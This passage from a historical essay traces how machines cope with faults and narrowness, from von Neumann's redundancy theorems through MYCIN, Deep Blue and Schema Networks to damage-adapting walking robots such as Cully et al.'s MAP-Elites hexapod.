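That is 100 seconds for three situations and more than 300 billion years for twenty. Ashby concluded that people cannot learn this way, and that a large brain must contain many partly separate systems, so that one can adapt without upsetting the rest.

The method also works only if there is some warning before a mistake does serious harm. Ashby imagined a homeostat connected to a powerful spring that would drag the magnets away if they passed through one particular state. The machine would do nothing to avoid that state, because its connections changed only after a magnet had left its safe range. It could not act on a warning in advance, as a person does when leaving a building because a fire alarm has sounded.

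Human resilience depends on warning signals such as pain, as well as on tissue that heals. Ashby pointed out that people are vulnerable when these signals fail. He described a seven-year-old girl who had been unable to feel pain since birth. At the age of one she had broken and dislocated her arm without complaining, and her mother sometimes smelled burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove.

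The homeostat had many spare settings but no way to replace a broken magnet or relay. Keeping a machine running when its parts fail required a different approach.

### Three copies and a majority vote

The obvious remedy for an unreliable part is to use several copies of it. If two copies of a computer give different answers, at least one is wrong, but comparing them does not show which. With three copies, a *voter* can pass on whatever answer at least two of them give.

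Let r be each copy's *reliability*, the probability that it gives the right answer. Suppose that the copies fail independently and that the voter never fails. The probability that all three are right is r^3. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, each with probability r^2(1 − r). Adding these gives the reliability of the whole system:

R = r^3 + 3r^2(1 − r) = 3r^2 − 2r^3.

If r = 0.9, then R = 2.43 − 1.458 = 0.972, so the chance of a wrong answer falls from 10% to 2.8%. If r = 0.4, then R = 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352, which is worse than using a single copy. The improvement, R − r, equals r(1 − r)(2r − 1). This is positive when r is between one half and one and negative when r is between zero and one half, so voting helps only if each copy is right more than half the time.

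Real voters also fail. If the voter reverses the majority result 1% of the time, the system's reliability drops from 0.972 to about 0.963. If the voter has the same 10% error rate as the copies, the system's reliability drops to about 0.878, which is worse than the 0.9 of a single copy with no voter.

### Von Neumann's threshold

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) wanted to know whether someone could build a reliable machine if every component, including those that did the voting, sometimes gave the wrong output. He presented this work in lectures at the California Institute of Technology, and it was published in 1956.

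Von Neumann assumed that each component errs with the same probability, ε. If three lines carry copies of one signal, and each is wrong with probability η, then a majority vote by one such component is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η^2 − 2η^3).

The expression 3η^2 − 2η^3 is the chance that at least two of the three lines are wrong, and the rest of the formula adds the voter's own errors. Now suppose that a signal passes through many rounds of voting. Its error rate will settle where η* = η. Besides the useless solution η = 1/2, where the output is no better than a coin toss, this equation has the solutions

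η = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

If the component error rate ε is less than 1/6, a signal that starts out better than a coin toss settles at a steady error rate below 50%. When components err 8% of the time, for instance, it settles at roughly 10%. If ε is above 1/6, every round brings the signal closer to a coin toss.

This calculation covers only the favourable case in which all three inputs should agree. In a working computer, components also combine signals that are supposed to differ, and errors accumulate there because no majority vote corrects them. Von Neumann's full proof therefore used three copies of the machinery before every step and took a majority vote of their outputs. He showed that this could control errors in a calculation of any length if each component erred less than 0.73% of the time. With components that erred 0.41% of the time, each final output would be wrong at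 most 2% of the time.

The construction needed an impractical number of parts, because every additional step in the longest chain of operations roughly tripled the total. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 components. The output could also be no more reliable than the last component to handle it.

Von Neumann avoided both problems with a method he called *multiplexing*. Each yes-or-no signal travels along a large bundle of lines instead of one. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of its lines are active and no if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a failure. Separate components process the lines in parallel, so one bad component corrupts only one line in the bundle.

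Errors can still build up as bundles combine. In von Neumann's example with five lines to a bundle, two bundles with one wrong line each could produce a bundle with two wrong lines. He therefore followed each operation with a restoring stage, which splits every line into three, shuffles them and takes majority votes in groups of three. If 10% of the lines are wrong beforehand, about 2.8% are wrong afterwards, and another round reduces that to about 0.2%, not counting new errors. Shuffling keeps copies of one wrong line out of the same vote. Without it, a mistake in a machine whose signals loop back could keep returning to the same place and become permanent.

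Von Neumann based his detailed figures on a component that gives a signal unless both of its inputs are active. With this component, multiplexing could work only if components erred less than 1.07% of the time. At an error rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 lines would fail in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 lines would fail in only two or three operations out of ten billion.

He applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds, that was to run for eight hours between errors. It would need bundles of about 14,000 lines, and so at least 35 million tubes, which he called impractical with the technology of his time. But he had assumed an error rate of 0.5%, and good relays were already millions of times more reliable than that, so real machines needed far less redundancy. By the same calculation, only 25% more lines would make the computer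 about 1,600 times more reliable.

Von Neumann wondered whether brains work in the same way, but warned that it was dangerous to mistake a model for the real thing. His friend Warren McCulloch, who studied networks of idealised neurons, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because, to get acceptable reliability, he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. His theorem proves that a reliable machine can have unreliable parts, but brains may be reliable for a quite different reason.

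### When all the copies fail together

The calculations above hold only if faults are independent. Suppose the three copies with r = 0.9 share a power supply that has a 2% chance of failing and disabling all of them. The system then works only if the supply works and the vote is correct, so its reliability is 0.98 × 0.972, or about 0.953. Engineers call the failure of several copies from one shared cause a *common-cause failure*. Adding more copies on the same supply cannot raise the reliability above 0.98.

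Three copies of Deep Thought plugged into one socket would have forfeited the game just as one did. Identical programs can fail for the same reason even in separate buildings. Three copies of the chess network that played Horde badly would all vote for the same bad move. Engineers can give each copy its own power supply and have separate teams write the programs, but the teams may still misunderstand the task in the same way.

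Von Neumann called his assumption of a constant error rate "unrealistic", since components differ from one another and their error rates can change with time and surroundings. According to McCulloch in *The Stability of Biological Systems*, he also used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to alter the thresholds at which his neurons fired, and still think, speak and walk. Whiskey affects neurons throughout the brain at once, so majority voting among neurons that fail independently does not explain why he could still walk. The brain evidently copes with some disturbances that affect many neurons at once, but not with the loss of oxygen when the heart stops.

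Permanent failures are another limit. If one of three copies fails and nobody replaces it, the other two must both be right for the correct answer to win a majority. With r = 0.9, that happens only 81% of the time, so the damaged system is less reliable than a single copy.

Triplication without repair does not make a machine last longer on average. Suppose each copy has the same constant risk of failing at any moment. With three copies running, the first failure comes on average after a third of one copy's expected life. With two left, the next comes on average after another half of that life. The majority is therefore lost after five sixths of the time a single copy would be expected to last. Triplication without repair is still useful for a job that is short compared with the life of the parts.

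Voting can also hide the first copy's failure, which was the worry behind von Neumann's remark about conspicuous errors. A triplicated computer therefore needs an alarm that reports when the copies disagree, as well as a voter that outvotes the bad copy, and someone or something then has to replace that copy. In later work on the theory, Gács (1986) noted that stored information also decays in a machine with unreliable components unless the machine actively maintains it.

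### How much of the fragility objection survives

Von Neumann proved that a machine need not fail when one of its parts does. Many computers in 1948 did fail this way, but that was because of how people had built them. In practice, machines were often still fragile in 1956.

Repair was the largest practical gap between these machines and people. Von Neumann had observed in 1948 that an injured organism tends to restore itself, while a machine hit with a sledgehammer does not. The homeostat rearranged working parts and the multiplexed computer outvoted faulty ones, but neither could make a new part, and both would have stopped without electricity. A human body grows new skin and mends broken bones, though it cannot regrow a lost arm and needs food, water and air to make any repairs.

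The designs also dealt with different problems. Von Neumann's machine would continue its original task while scattered components failed, but it could not find a new method if damage made the old one useless. The homeostat could find a new arrangement, but only by blind trial and only for a task as simple as centring four magnets. A walking machine that loses a leg has to find a new way to walk before it has fallen too many times. Engineers made substantial progress on that problem only after 2006, with robots that adapted to damage to their bodies. Operators of modern data centres still have to deal with failed parts and shared power supplies.

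## 1972 to 2018: programs that excelled at one task and failed just outside it

Turing thought that building a flexible machine was mainly a matter of programming it, and his replies described what a machine might do once somebody found the right program. By 1965 there were programs that proved geometry theorems, solved calculus problems and played good draughts, but each was useless for any other task. Over the next fifty years programmers wrote a great many programs that did one task well but failed at slightly different ones, and these failures made Turing's replies look too easy.

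### Know-how that experts cannot write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the best-known attack on this research, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. He argued that skill rests mostly on know-how. A chess master often sees a good move at a glance, before she can say why it is good. If asked for a rule, she may say not to bring the queen out early, but she knows many positions in which she should, and no list of exceptions would be complete. She also has to judge whether the rule applies to the current position. A second rule could tell her when to apply the first, but then she would have to judge when to apply the second.

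This was bad news for *expert systems*, programs meant to give a specialist's advice. Programmers built them by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, objected that experts are rarely aware of how they do what they do. He granted that a few such systems had succeeded, but only in fields so closely fenced off that a program could manage without common sense. The record up to then seemed to favour him. Turing had predicted in 1947 that there would be intelligent computers by the end of the century, and with three years left Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, thought it time to judge the prediction. (The second Dreyfus is Hubert's brother Stuart.)

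The argument is strong against trying to program a machine with an expert's rules, but much weaker against machines in general. As Turing had pointed out, an expert who cannot state her rules may still have a brain that works by laws. A machine might also play well by a method no expert uses. A reviewer of Dreyfus's book noted in The New York Review of Books that a program called MacHack had beaten Dreyfus at chess. The reviewer also complained that researchers had already become more cautious and turned to accumulating know-how, so Dreyfus's stories of their boasts and disappointments had less and less to do with their prospects.

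### What an action leaves unchanged

Programs that reasoned from written facts had another difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They meant the difficulty of getting a program to work out what an action leaves unchanged. Wheeler uses the term more broadly, for the difficulty of finding what is relevant.

Suppose a robot has stored four facts: the tray is in the hall, the cup is in the hall, the cup is on the tray, and the lamp is on. Its programmers have also given it a rule that after it carries the tray to the kitchen, the tray is in the kitchen. By strict logic, the robot can't conclude from this that the lamp is still on. The programmers could add that carrying a tray doesn't affect lamps, but they would need a similar statement for every action and every fact it doesn't affect. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that comes to nearly 100,000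 statements.

The obvious remedy is to assume that everything stays the same unless a rule says otherwise. The robot would then be right about the lamp, but it would still list the cup as being in the hall. The programmers can add a rule that things on a tray travel with it, but then they need more rules for a cup that slides off when the tray tilts and for the tea that spills on the carpet. Logicians found neat ways to state the general assumption, but a robot that relies on it will still miss any side effect that nobody thought to write a rule for.

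Chess programs avoid these difficulties because a move changes at most four of the 64 squares (when a player castles), and the rules specify every change. This is one reason why success at chess did little to prepare programs for tasks in a kitchen.

### The doctor that left out the patient

MYCIN was an expert system of the 1970s that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, and the doctor typed single words or standard phrases in reply. Its knowledge consisted of rules, each with an action to carry out when a pattern matched what the program had recorded. These rules produced all its questions and recommendations. It could also explain its reasoning, so the doctor could decide whether to accept it.

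When used as its designers intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts on bacterial diseases. But McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that when a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes severe diarrhoea, and the patient would most likely have died from loss of fluid long before then. Any doctor would know to treat the fluid loss first.

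McCarthy traced such failures to what MYCIN could represent. It had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It could not really reason about patients either, because it never compared one with another. For the same reason, it would have been hard to make MYCIN learn from its cases. When a user named a bacterium identified after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response".

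Intestinal infections lay outside MYCIN's field, so the cholera case is a fair test of whether the program could detect that limit, but not of its medical knowledge. McCarthy also pointed out that the doctor would presumably know about the diarrhoea and look elsewhere for how to treat it. MYCIN could therefore be useful without common sense as long as its user had some, much as Deep Junior could play a match without being able to restart itself.

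The roboticist Hans Moravec joked that a diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. One response was to write down the missing common sense. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) described Cyc, a ten-year project in Texas whose builders expected to need more than 100 million logical sentences about everyday objects and actions. Moravec warned that each new fact could interact with all the others, creating more combinations than existing programs could handle.

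### Why a chess machine could not move the pieces

Moravec had noticed a different gap, between reasoning and handling physical objects. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that did pure reasoning worked about as well and as fast as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, two desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, while the best robot anyone could have built to find and move ordinary pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

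Reasoning is easier to build into machines than perception and movement, an observation that became known as *Moravec's paradox*. Hans Moravec explained it by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. Chess looks harder to us than picking up a pawn because far fewer people can do it well.

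Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. He compared the human retina with computer-vision programs and calculated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second.

So he thought the obstacle was a shortage of computing power, not a barrier in principle. He expected useful general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, followed by a second generation that would learn from mishaps. Such a robot would have several ways to do each step of a job, each with a score that fell after a collision and rose after a success. If it kept banging its elbow while chopping beef with its right hand, it would gradually switch to its left. This design resembles Ashby's homeostat, but with a memory of what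 had worked.

In his later *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that robots began to do things that had been impossible, such as driving long distances fast, when their computers became about a hundred times more powerful during the 1990s. But his timetable was still too optimistic. By about 2017 a good graphics card could do ten trillion operations a second, yet no household had a robot that could be trusted with food. Better hardware was only part of what was needed, and Turing had admitted the same about storage in his letter to Worsley.

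### Starting with insects

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, drew a more radical conclusion from the same evolutionary history. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that researchers should start with simple robots that work in the real world and add abilities one at a time. He thought reasoning and language would be fairly simple once a machine could move around and keep itself going in changing surroundings, because evolution had spent most of its time on those abilities.

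His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices and collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Separate behaviours, each connected to sensors, ran side by side without a central plan or list of facts, and a simple network settled which of them controlled the motors. When Herbert's laser found something shaped like a can, one behaviour drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can. The arm began to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped, without any message from the behaviour that had driven it there. The hand closed when something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would grasp it and pull back its arm, although nobody had programmed it to take cans from people.

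Herbert avoided the frame problem by looking again instead of working out what had changed. In Brooks's words, "the world is its own best model". This works for a can the robot can see on a desk, but not for things it can't currently sense, such as whether the office will be locked by the time it gets back.

Brooks expected people to object that his robots couldn't do some other task. He answered that nobody complains when a medical expert system can't climb mountains, and that it would be equally unfair to dismiss an elephant's intelligence because elephants don't play chess. This is a good defence of an early-stage research programme, but it also means accepting that Herbert was as narrow as MYCIN, with a different speciality. Brooks listed unsolved problems, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate and how to get a machine to build or modify its own behaviours.

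In his reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni disputed the need for robots at all. He argued that operating systems and databases are also real environments, where researchers could study complete agents more cheaply and without first solving the mechanics of perception and movement. Later language-model agents, which work mostly with files and websites, are closer to his approach. Their success does not close the gap Moravec described, because they mostly avoid physical work.

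### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its method went back to an outline by Claude Shannon in 1949. The program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, gives each final position a score, and works backwards. When it is the computer's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position it can move to. When it is the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the worst one for the computer:

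V(position) = max V(next positions) if the computer is to move,
V(position) = min V(next positions) if the opponent is to move.

Suppose the computer has two moves, A and B. After A the opponent can choose between positions that score +1 and 0, and after B between +3 and −5. A good opponent would choose 0 after A and −5 after B, so A is better. Once the program has calculated that A is worth 0 and found the reply to B that scores −5, it can skip the other replies to B. This is called *alpha-beta pruning*, and it lets a program search roughly twice as far ahead in the same time if it examines good moves first.

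Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, explained how Deep Blue, which he had helped to design, divided its search for a move. In a typical search twelve moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, one processor searched the first four. This produced about a thousand times as many positions, which 30 processors then searched for four more moves. They passed the resulting positions to 480 special chess chips, which searched the last four. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the whole machine averaged about 200 million positions a second. It followed forcing sequences, such as series of checks and captures, to a depth of about 40 moves.

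Each chip generated legal chess moves, detected repeated positions, scored positions and controlled its part of the search. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work for one position. This specialization made the chips fast, but they could not do anything else. They were rather like the organs in Descartes's machine, each arranged for a particular action. The processors that controlled them belonged to a general-purpose IBM supercomputer, which could run other programs, but giving the chess program different data would not have enabled it to forecast the weather.

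Deep Blue's ability to adjust during a match came mostly from its team. In the earlier match, in 1996, the score was level after four games, but Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu commented that humans learn, while computers "also 'learn' but not very well". For the rematch, he made it possible to change how much weight the chips gave each feature of a position, and the team changed these settings between games.

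### What the victory was worth

Many commentators said Deep Blue was not intelligent because it searched millions of moves blindly. The computer scientist Drew McDermott agreed with their conclusion but not their reason. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not intelligent themselves. A single neuron is as blind as a chess chip. Grandmasters may choose moves by unconsciously comparing the position with thousands they have studied, and a computer that did the same would look equally mechanical. His argument is also a useful reply to Dreyfus, because it implies that an expert's inability to describe a process is weak evidence about what the process is.

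McDermott thought Deep Blue's real problem was its narrowness. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. Gunderson's objection that winning one game demonstrates only one ability applies exactly to Deep Blue.

Researchers had long called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, a simple subject for studying something larger. In *AI as Sport*, his 1997 review of a book on computer chess, McCarthy complained that they had behaved like geneticists who spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. He also doubted that Deep Blue was general even within chess. He imagined the game on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play almost as well as usual, because they divide a position into regions and consider each one separately. Programs of the time would be unable to look far ahead, because they treated the position as a whole.

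A rough calculation supports McCarthy's claim about the programs. If the wider board gave each side four times as many moves, a search twelve moves deep would take about 4^6, or 4,096, times as long, even with ideal pruning. A move that took Deep Blue three minutes would then take more than eight days. McCarthy offered no experiment to support his claim about people, though Lichess players cope with stranger variants.

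Chung-Jen Tan, the manager of the IBM team, said after the 1996 match that "This chess project is not AI", in an interview that Horgan published in *Scientific American* as *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Tan hoped to learn how to use many processors together on other complex problems. The engineers could take what they learned to a new project, but the machine could not. The historian Nathan Ensmenger concluded in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that computer chess had produced few basic theoretical insights, and that the success of fast searching had drawn researchers away from more general methods.

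### Networks that learned one version of a game

Programs that learn had always been a rival to programs made of rules and searches. Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two schools of artificial intelligence, one that took problem solving as its model of intelligence and one that took learning. Learning offered a way around the difficulty with experts, because nobody has to state the rules. By 2015 a DeepMind network had learned to play many Atari video games at a human level, but it had to train on each one separately.

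In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious AI tested how much such a network had learned about Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. They trained a network on the standard game with A3C, a well-known reinforcement-learning method, and then changed the game without letting the network train further. In one version they moved the paddle up by a few pixels. In others they put a wall in the middle of the screen, made a group of bricks reappear in a new place after each hit, or removed the bricks and launched three balls for the player to keep in the air.

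They compared the network with a system of their own, the Schema Network. These were the average scores:

| Change to the game | A3C, picture only | A3C, also given the objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle slightly higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Moving target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

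The A3C network had learned which action to take when the screen looked a certain way, so a different screen could make what it had learned useless. The Schema Network learned small rules of cause and effect, such as that a ball bounces when it hits a paddle. It predicted that something would happen if the conditions of at least one rule were met. If no rule predicted that an object would move, the network predicted that the object would stay where it was, which is the usual remedy for the frame problem. It chose its actions by working backwards from a reward to the moves that would produce it. Moving the paddle did not change these rules, so the network could make a new plan without learning anything new.

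The comparison favoured the Schema Network in several ways. Its inventors ran the test and gave it a list of objects, so it never had to work out from the pixels what a paddle was. Giving A3C the same kind of information helped in two of the four versions. A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, while the best-known Atari networks had used tens of millions, and its scores varied widely from game to game. Kansky and colleagues reported no A3C score on the unaltered game in this comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of its weakness came from the changes. The Schema Network's world was also simple, since nothing in it happened by chance. The study is good evidence that a network can learn a game without learning how its parts work, but poor evidence of how badly the best networks of 2017 would have done.

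These results come from older systems. Researchers soon began to train game-playing networks on thousands of randomly generated levels instead of one fixed level, which usually made them better at levels they had not seen. A user can also tell a language model that the paddle has moved. But training on varied levels prepares a system for more changes of the same kind, so handling those changes is weak evidence of adaptability. In 2019 François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and later tests have tried to do that.

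### Whether narrow successes add up

In 2016, three months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, the Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy wrote an essay against the fear that machines would soon surpass human intelligence in general. *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017) rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale that machines are gradually climbing. He thought there were many kinds of intelligence, and that each famous system was very good at one narrow task and hopeless at everything else. Deep Blue played chess, AlphaGo played Go, a car called Boss won a race for self-driving vehicles in 2007, and IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. When companies adapted such systems to new fields, the resulting systems were also narrow.

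One could connect all these specialist programs with what Bundy called a "Big Switch", which sends each task to the right one. He noted that most researchers thought this inadequate, because people routinely combine several abilities in one piece of thinking. A switch would also face the difficulty Wheeler raised, since something would have to recognise which specialist the situation required.

Bundy expected the areas where machines succeed to widen gradually and their areas of "dumbness" to narrow without disappearing. He predicted many very different machines, each suited to its task, but did not claim that general machine intelligence was impossible.

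The first systems to follow fitted his picture fairly well. DeepMind's AlphaZero, in 2017, used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each game needed its own trained network. Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, fitted it less well because a single trained network played Atari games, described pictures, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm, although it did many of these only moderately well.

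Large language models are the strongest evidence against Bundy's forecast that people would get breadth by coordinating many narrow systems, which turned out to be wrong for work with text. The same weights can translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a chess opening, and the model can combine such abilities in one answer without switching to another system. Asked about a patient with cholera, a current model will normally recommend replacing lost fluids before it discusses antibiotics.

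His argument has held up better than his forecast. Engineers gave language models their breadth by training one network on an enormous variety of text, not by combining earlier programs such as Deep Blue and Watson. Success at a long list of tasks is also weaker evidence of general capability than it appears, because the training text may have covered most of them. Language models also need a robot to carry out physical tasks that they can explain, such as picking up a pawn.

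Bundy worried that people would see a machine excel at one thing and trust it with another. He wanted every system to model its own limits and warn users when they went beyond them. MYCIN gave no such warning about cholera. A language model can give one, but it also sometimes gives a false answer with no sign of doubt. Because it can discuss almost anything, its users may find it harder than MYCIN's doctors did to tell when a question is outside the area where it is reliable.

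## 2006 to 2026: robots that adapt to a damaged body

Robots that walk or handle objects have legs, motors and joints that can break. A person who sprains an ankle usually finds a limp that hurts less within a few steps, without knowing which ligament has torn. Robots traditionally relied instead on sensors to diagnose a fault and a stored plan for each fault that engineers expected, so a robot could not adapt if the diagnosis was wrong or it had no plan for the fault.

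The number of such plans grows in much the way Descartes described. A six-legged robot with 18 motors has 2^18, or 262,144, combinations of working and dead motors, without counting bent legs or slippery floors. From 2006, several groups built robots that could find a new way to walk without a stored plan for the damage.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that modelled its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Its software allowed for eight limb parts but did not specify how they fitted together, so the robot had to work that out by moving.

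The robot started with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. The software then produced 15 *self-models*, which were simulated bodies with different arrangements of parts, and adjusted them until the same movement tilted them in roughly the same way. Quite different bodies could fit the early readings, so the software searched for a movement that would tilt the models as differently as possible, and the robot carried it out. For example, if one model had a part attached to the body and another had it attached to the end of a leg, moving that part's joint could tip the two models in different directions, and the robot's actual tilt would count against at least one of them. After 16 movements, the software took the best model, tried out gaits on it in simulation and sent a good one to the robot.

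Nearly all the trial and error took place in simulation, with about 250,000 simulated tests compared with 16 real movements. Earlier robots that recovered by physical trial and error had needed hundreds or thousands of attempts. Bongard told Scientific American that nobody could expect a planetary rover to make that many attempts, because "it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff."

Choosing movements by disagreement helped, but the robot still inferred the correct arrangement of its parts in only 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 of 30 for two versions that moved at random. It also had no way to check its model against its actual body. Runs in which the models agreed with each other tended to be more accurate, although the correlation was modest. The researchers therefore used the model from the run with the most agreement. The robot consistently moved forward with that model,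 though not exactly as far as the simulation predicted.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg, and the robot began testing itself again. The damaged leg's true length was 9.7 cm, and the robot's estimate was wrong by 2.2 cm on average. Random movements gave errors of 4.6 and 5.6 cm. Using the new model, the software found a different gait that moved the robot forward. But after the damage, the software could change only the sizes of the limbs in its models, not how they were connected, so the researchers had already narrowed the search to roughly the right kind of fault.

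Turing had suggested that a machine could be its own subject matter by predicting the effects of changes to its structure, and this robot did so in a simple way. Its self-model was only a working diagram of its limbs, so this doesn't make it self-aware. Lipson suggested to the science journalist Peter Weiss that cognitive scientists might use such robots to study whether people and animals rely on abstract representations of their own bodies.

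### A map of 13,000 gaits

A robot can also recover without diagnosing the damage. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a large set of gaits and a method for choosing which to try after it was damaged. The work appeared on the cover of *Nature* in 2015.

The robot's gait depended on 36 numbers, which set how far, when and for how long its joints moved. Each number could take 21 values, so there were 21^36 possible gaits, or about 4 × 10^47. Most were useless, and a damaged robot could never search through them all.

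Cully and colleagues therefore did most of the searching beforehand, in a simulation of the undamaged robot. They described each gait by six fractions, one for the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and rounded each fraction to 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. That produced a grid of 5^6, or 15,625, cells, each for a different style of walking. An algorithm called MAP-Elites then looked for the fastest gait in each cell:

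1. It generated 400 random gaits, simulated each for five seconds, and put it in the cell that matched its style.
2. It picked a stored gait at random, copied it and changed a few of the 36 numbers.
3. It simulated the new gait and found its cell. If the cell was empty or held a slower gait, the new one went in.
4. It repeated the last two steps until it had simulated 40 million gaits.

This took about two weeks on one 16-core computer and filled about 13,000 cells. A small change to a good gait of one style often produced a good gait of another, so searching for all the styles together was faster than searching for each separately. The algorithm even found a gait for the cell in which no foot ever touches the ground. The simulated robot turned onto its back and crawled on its elbows, according to *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"* from Loria, a French computer-science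 laboratory.

None of these simulations included a broken leg. The map was still useful after damage because it contained many gaits that barely used one leg or another. An intact robot had little use for these gaits, but if it lost its middle left leg, a gait that barely used that leg could be the best one left.

### How one failed gait changes the other predictions

The map predicts how fast each gait would be on an intact robot. Once the robot is damaged, many of these predictions are wrong, and it has to correct them without trying thousands of gaits. It does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that uses measurements of a quantity at a few points to estimate it at many others, assuming that similar points have similar values. The method also calculates how uncertain each estimate is.

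Let P(x) be the speed that the map predicts for gait x. Suppose the robot tries gait A and measures its speed. Ignoring a tiny allowance for measurement error, the corrected prediction for any gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, A) × (measured speed of A − P(A)).

Here k(x, A) is the similarity between the two gaits. It is 1 when each foot spends the same share of time on the ground in both gaits, and falls towards 0 as those shares differ more. With the settings that Cully and colleagues chose, two gaits that differ only in one foot's ground time have a similarity of about 0.9 if the difference is 15 percentage points, and about 0.2 if it is 70.

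The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiments. A damaged robot tries gait A, which the map predicted would reach 0.30 metres per second, and measures its speed at only 0.11, a shortfall of 0.19.

| Gait | Map's prediction (m/s) | Similarity to A | Corrected prediction (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0.29 − 0.9 × 0.19 ≈ 0.12 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.19 ≈ 0.21 |

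The robot tries C next. B looked like the second-best choice before the trial, but it uses the legs in nearly the same way as A and will probably fail for the same reason. One bad trial has ruled out a group of similar gaits, much as a person who finds it painful to put weight on one foot does not test every other way of doing so.

After several trials, the same correction becomes

μ(x) = P(x) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**m** − **p**),

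where **m** lists the measured speeds, **p** lists what the map predicted for those gaits, and **k** lists how similar x is to each of them. The table **K** contains the similarities among the tested gaits themselves, plus the allowance for measurement error. Multiplying by its inverse keeps two nearly identical trials from counting as two independent pieces of evidence.

The robot picks the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + 0.05σ(x), where μ(x) is the prediction and σ(x) is its uncertainty, so a gait gets a small bonus if the robot knows little about it. After one trial, σ is the square root of 1 − k². In the example, that is 0.44 for B and 0.98 for C, which raises their scores to about 0.14 and 0.26, so the robot still picks C. The bonus is small because much of the exploring already happened in simulation.

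The robot stops testing gaits when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. After it tests A, its best measurement is 0.11 and the target is 90% of 0.21, or about 0.19, so it continues. If C then reached 0.20, the robot would stop, unless the map held another gait with a corrected prediction above 0.22. The target falls as predictions fall, so a badly damaged robot can stop at a slow gait instead of searching for a speed it can no longer reach.

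### Five injuries and fourteen faults

Cully and colleagues tested the robot intact and with five kinds of injury, although the fifth was really a leg with a makeshift repair to its tip. They made eight maps and ran each condition five times with each map, which came to 240 runs on the physical robot. For comparison they used a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three. These were the speeds in metres per second, with medians for the adapted gaits:

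| Condition | Standard gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

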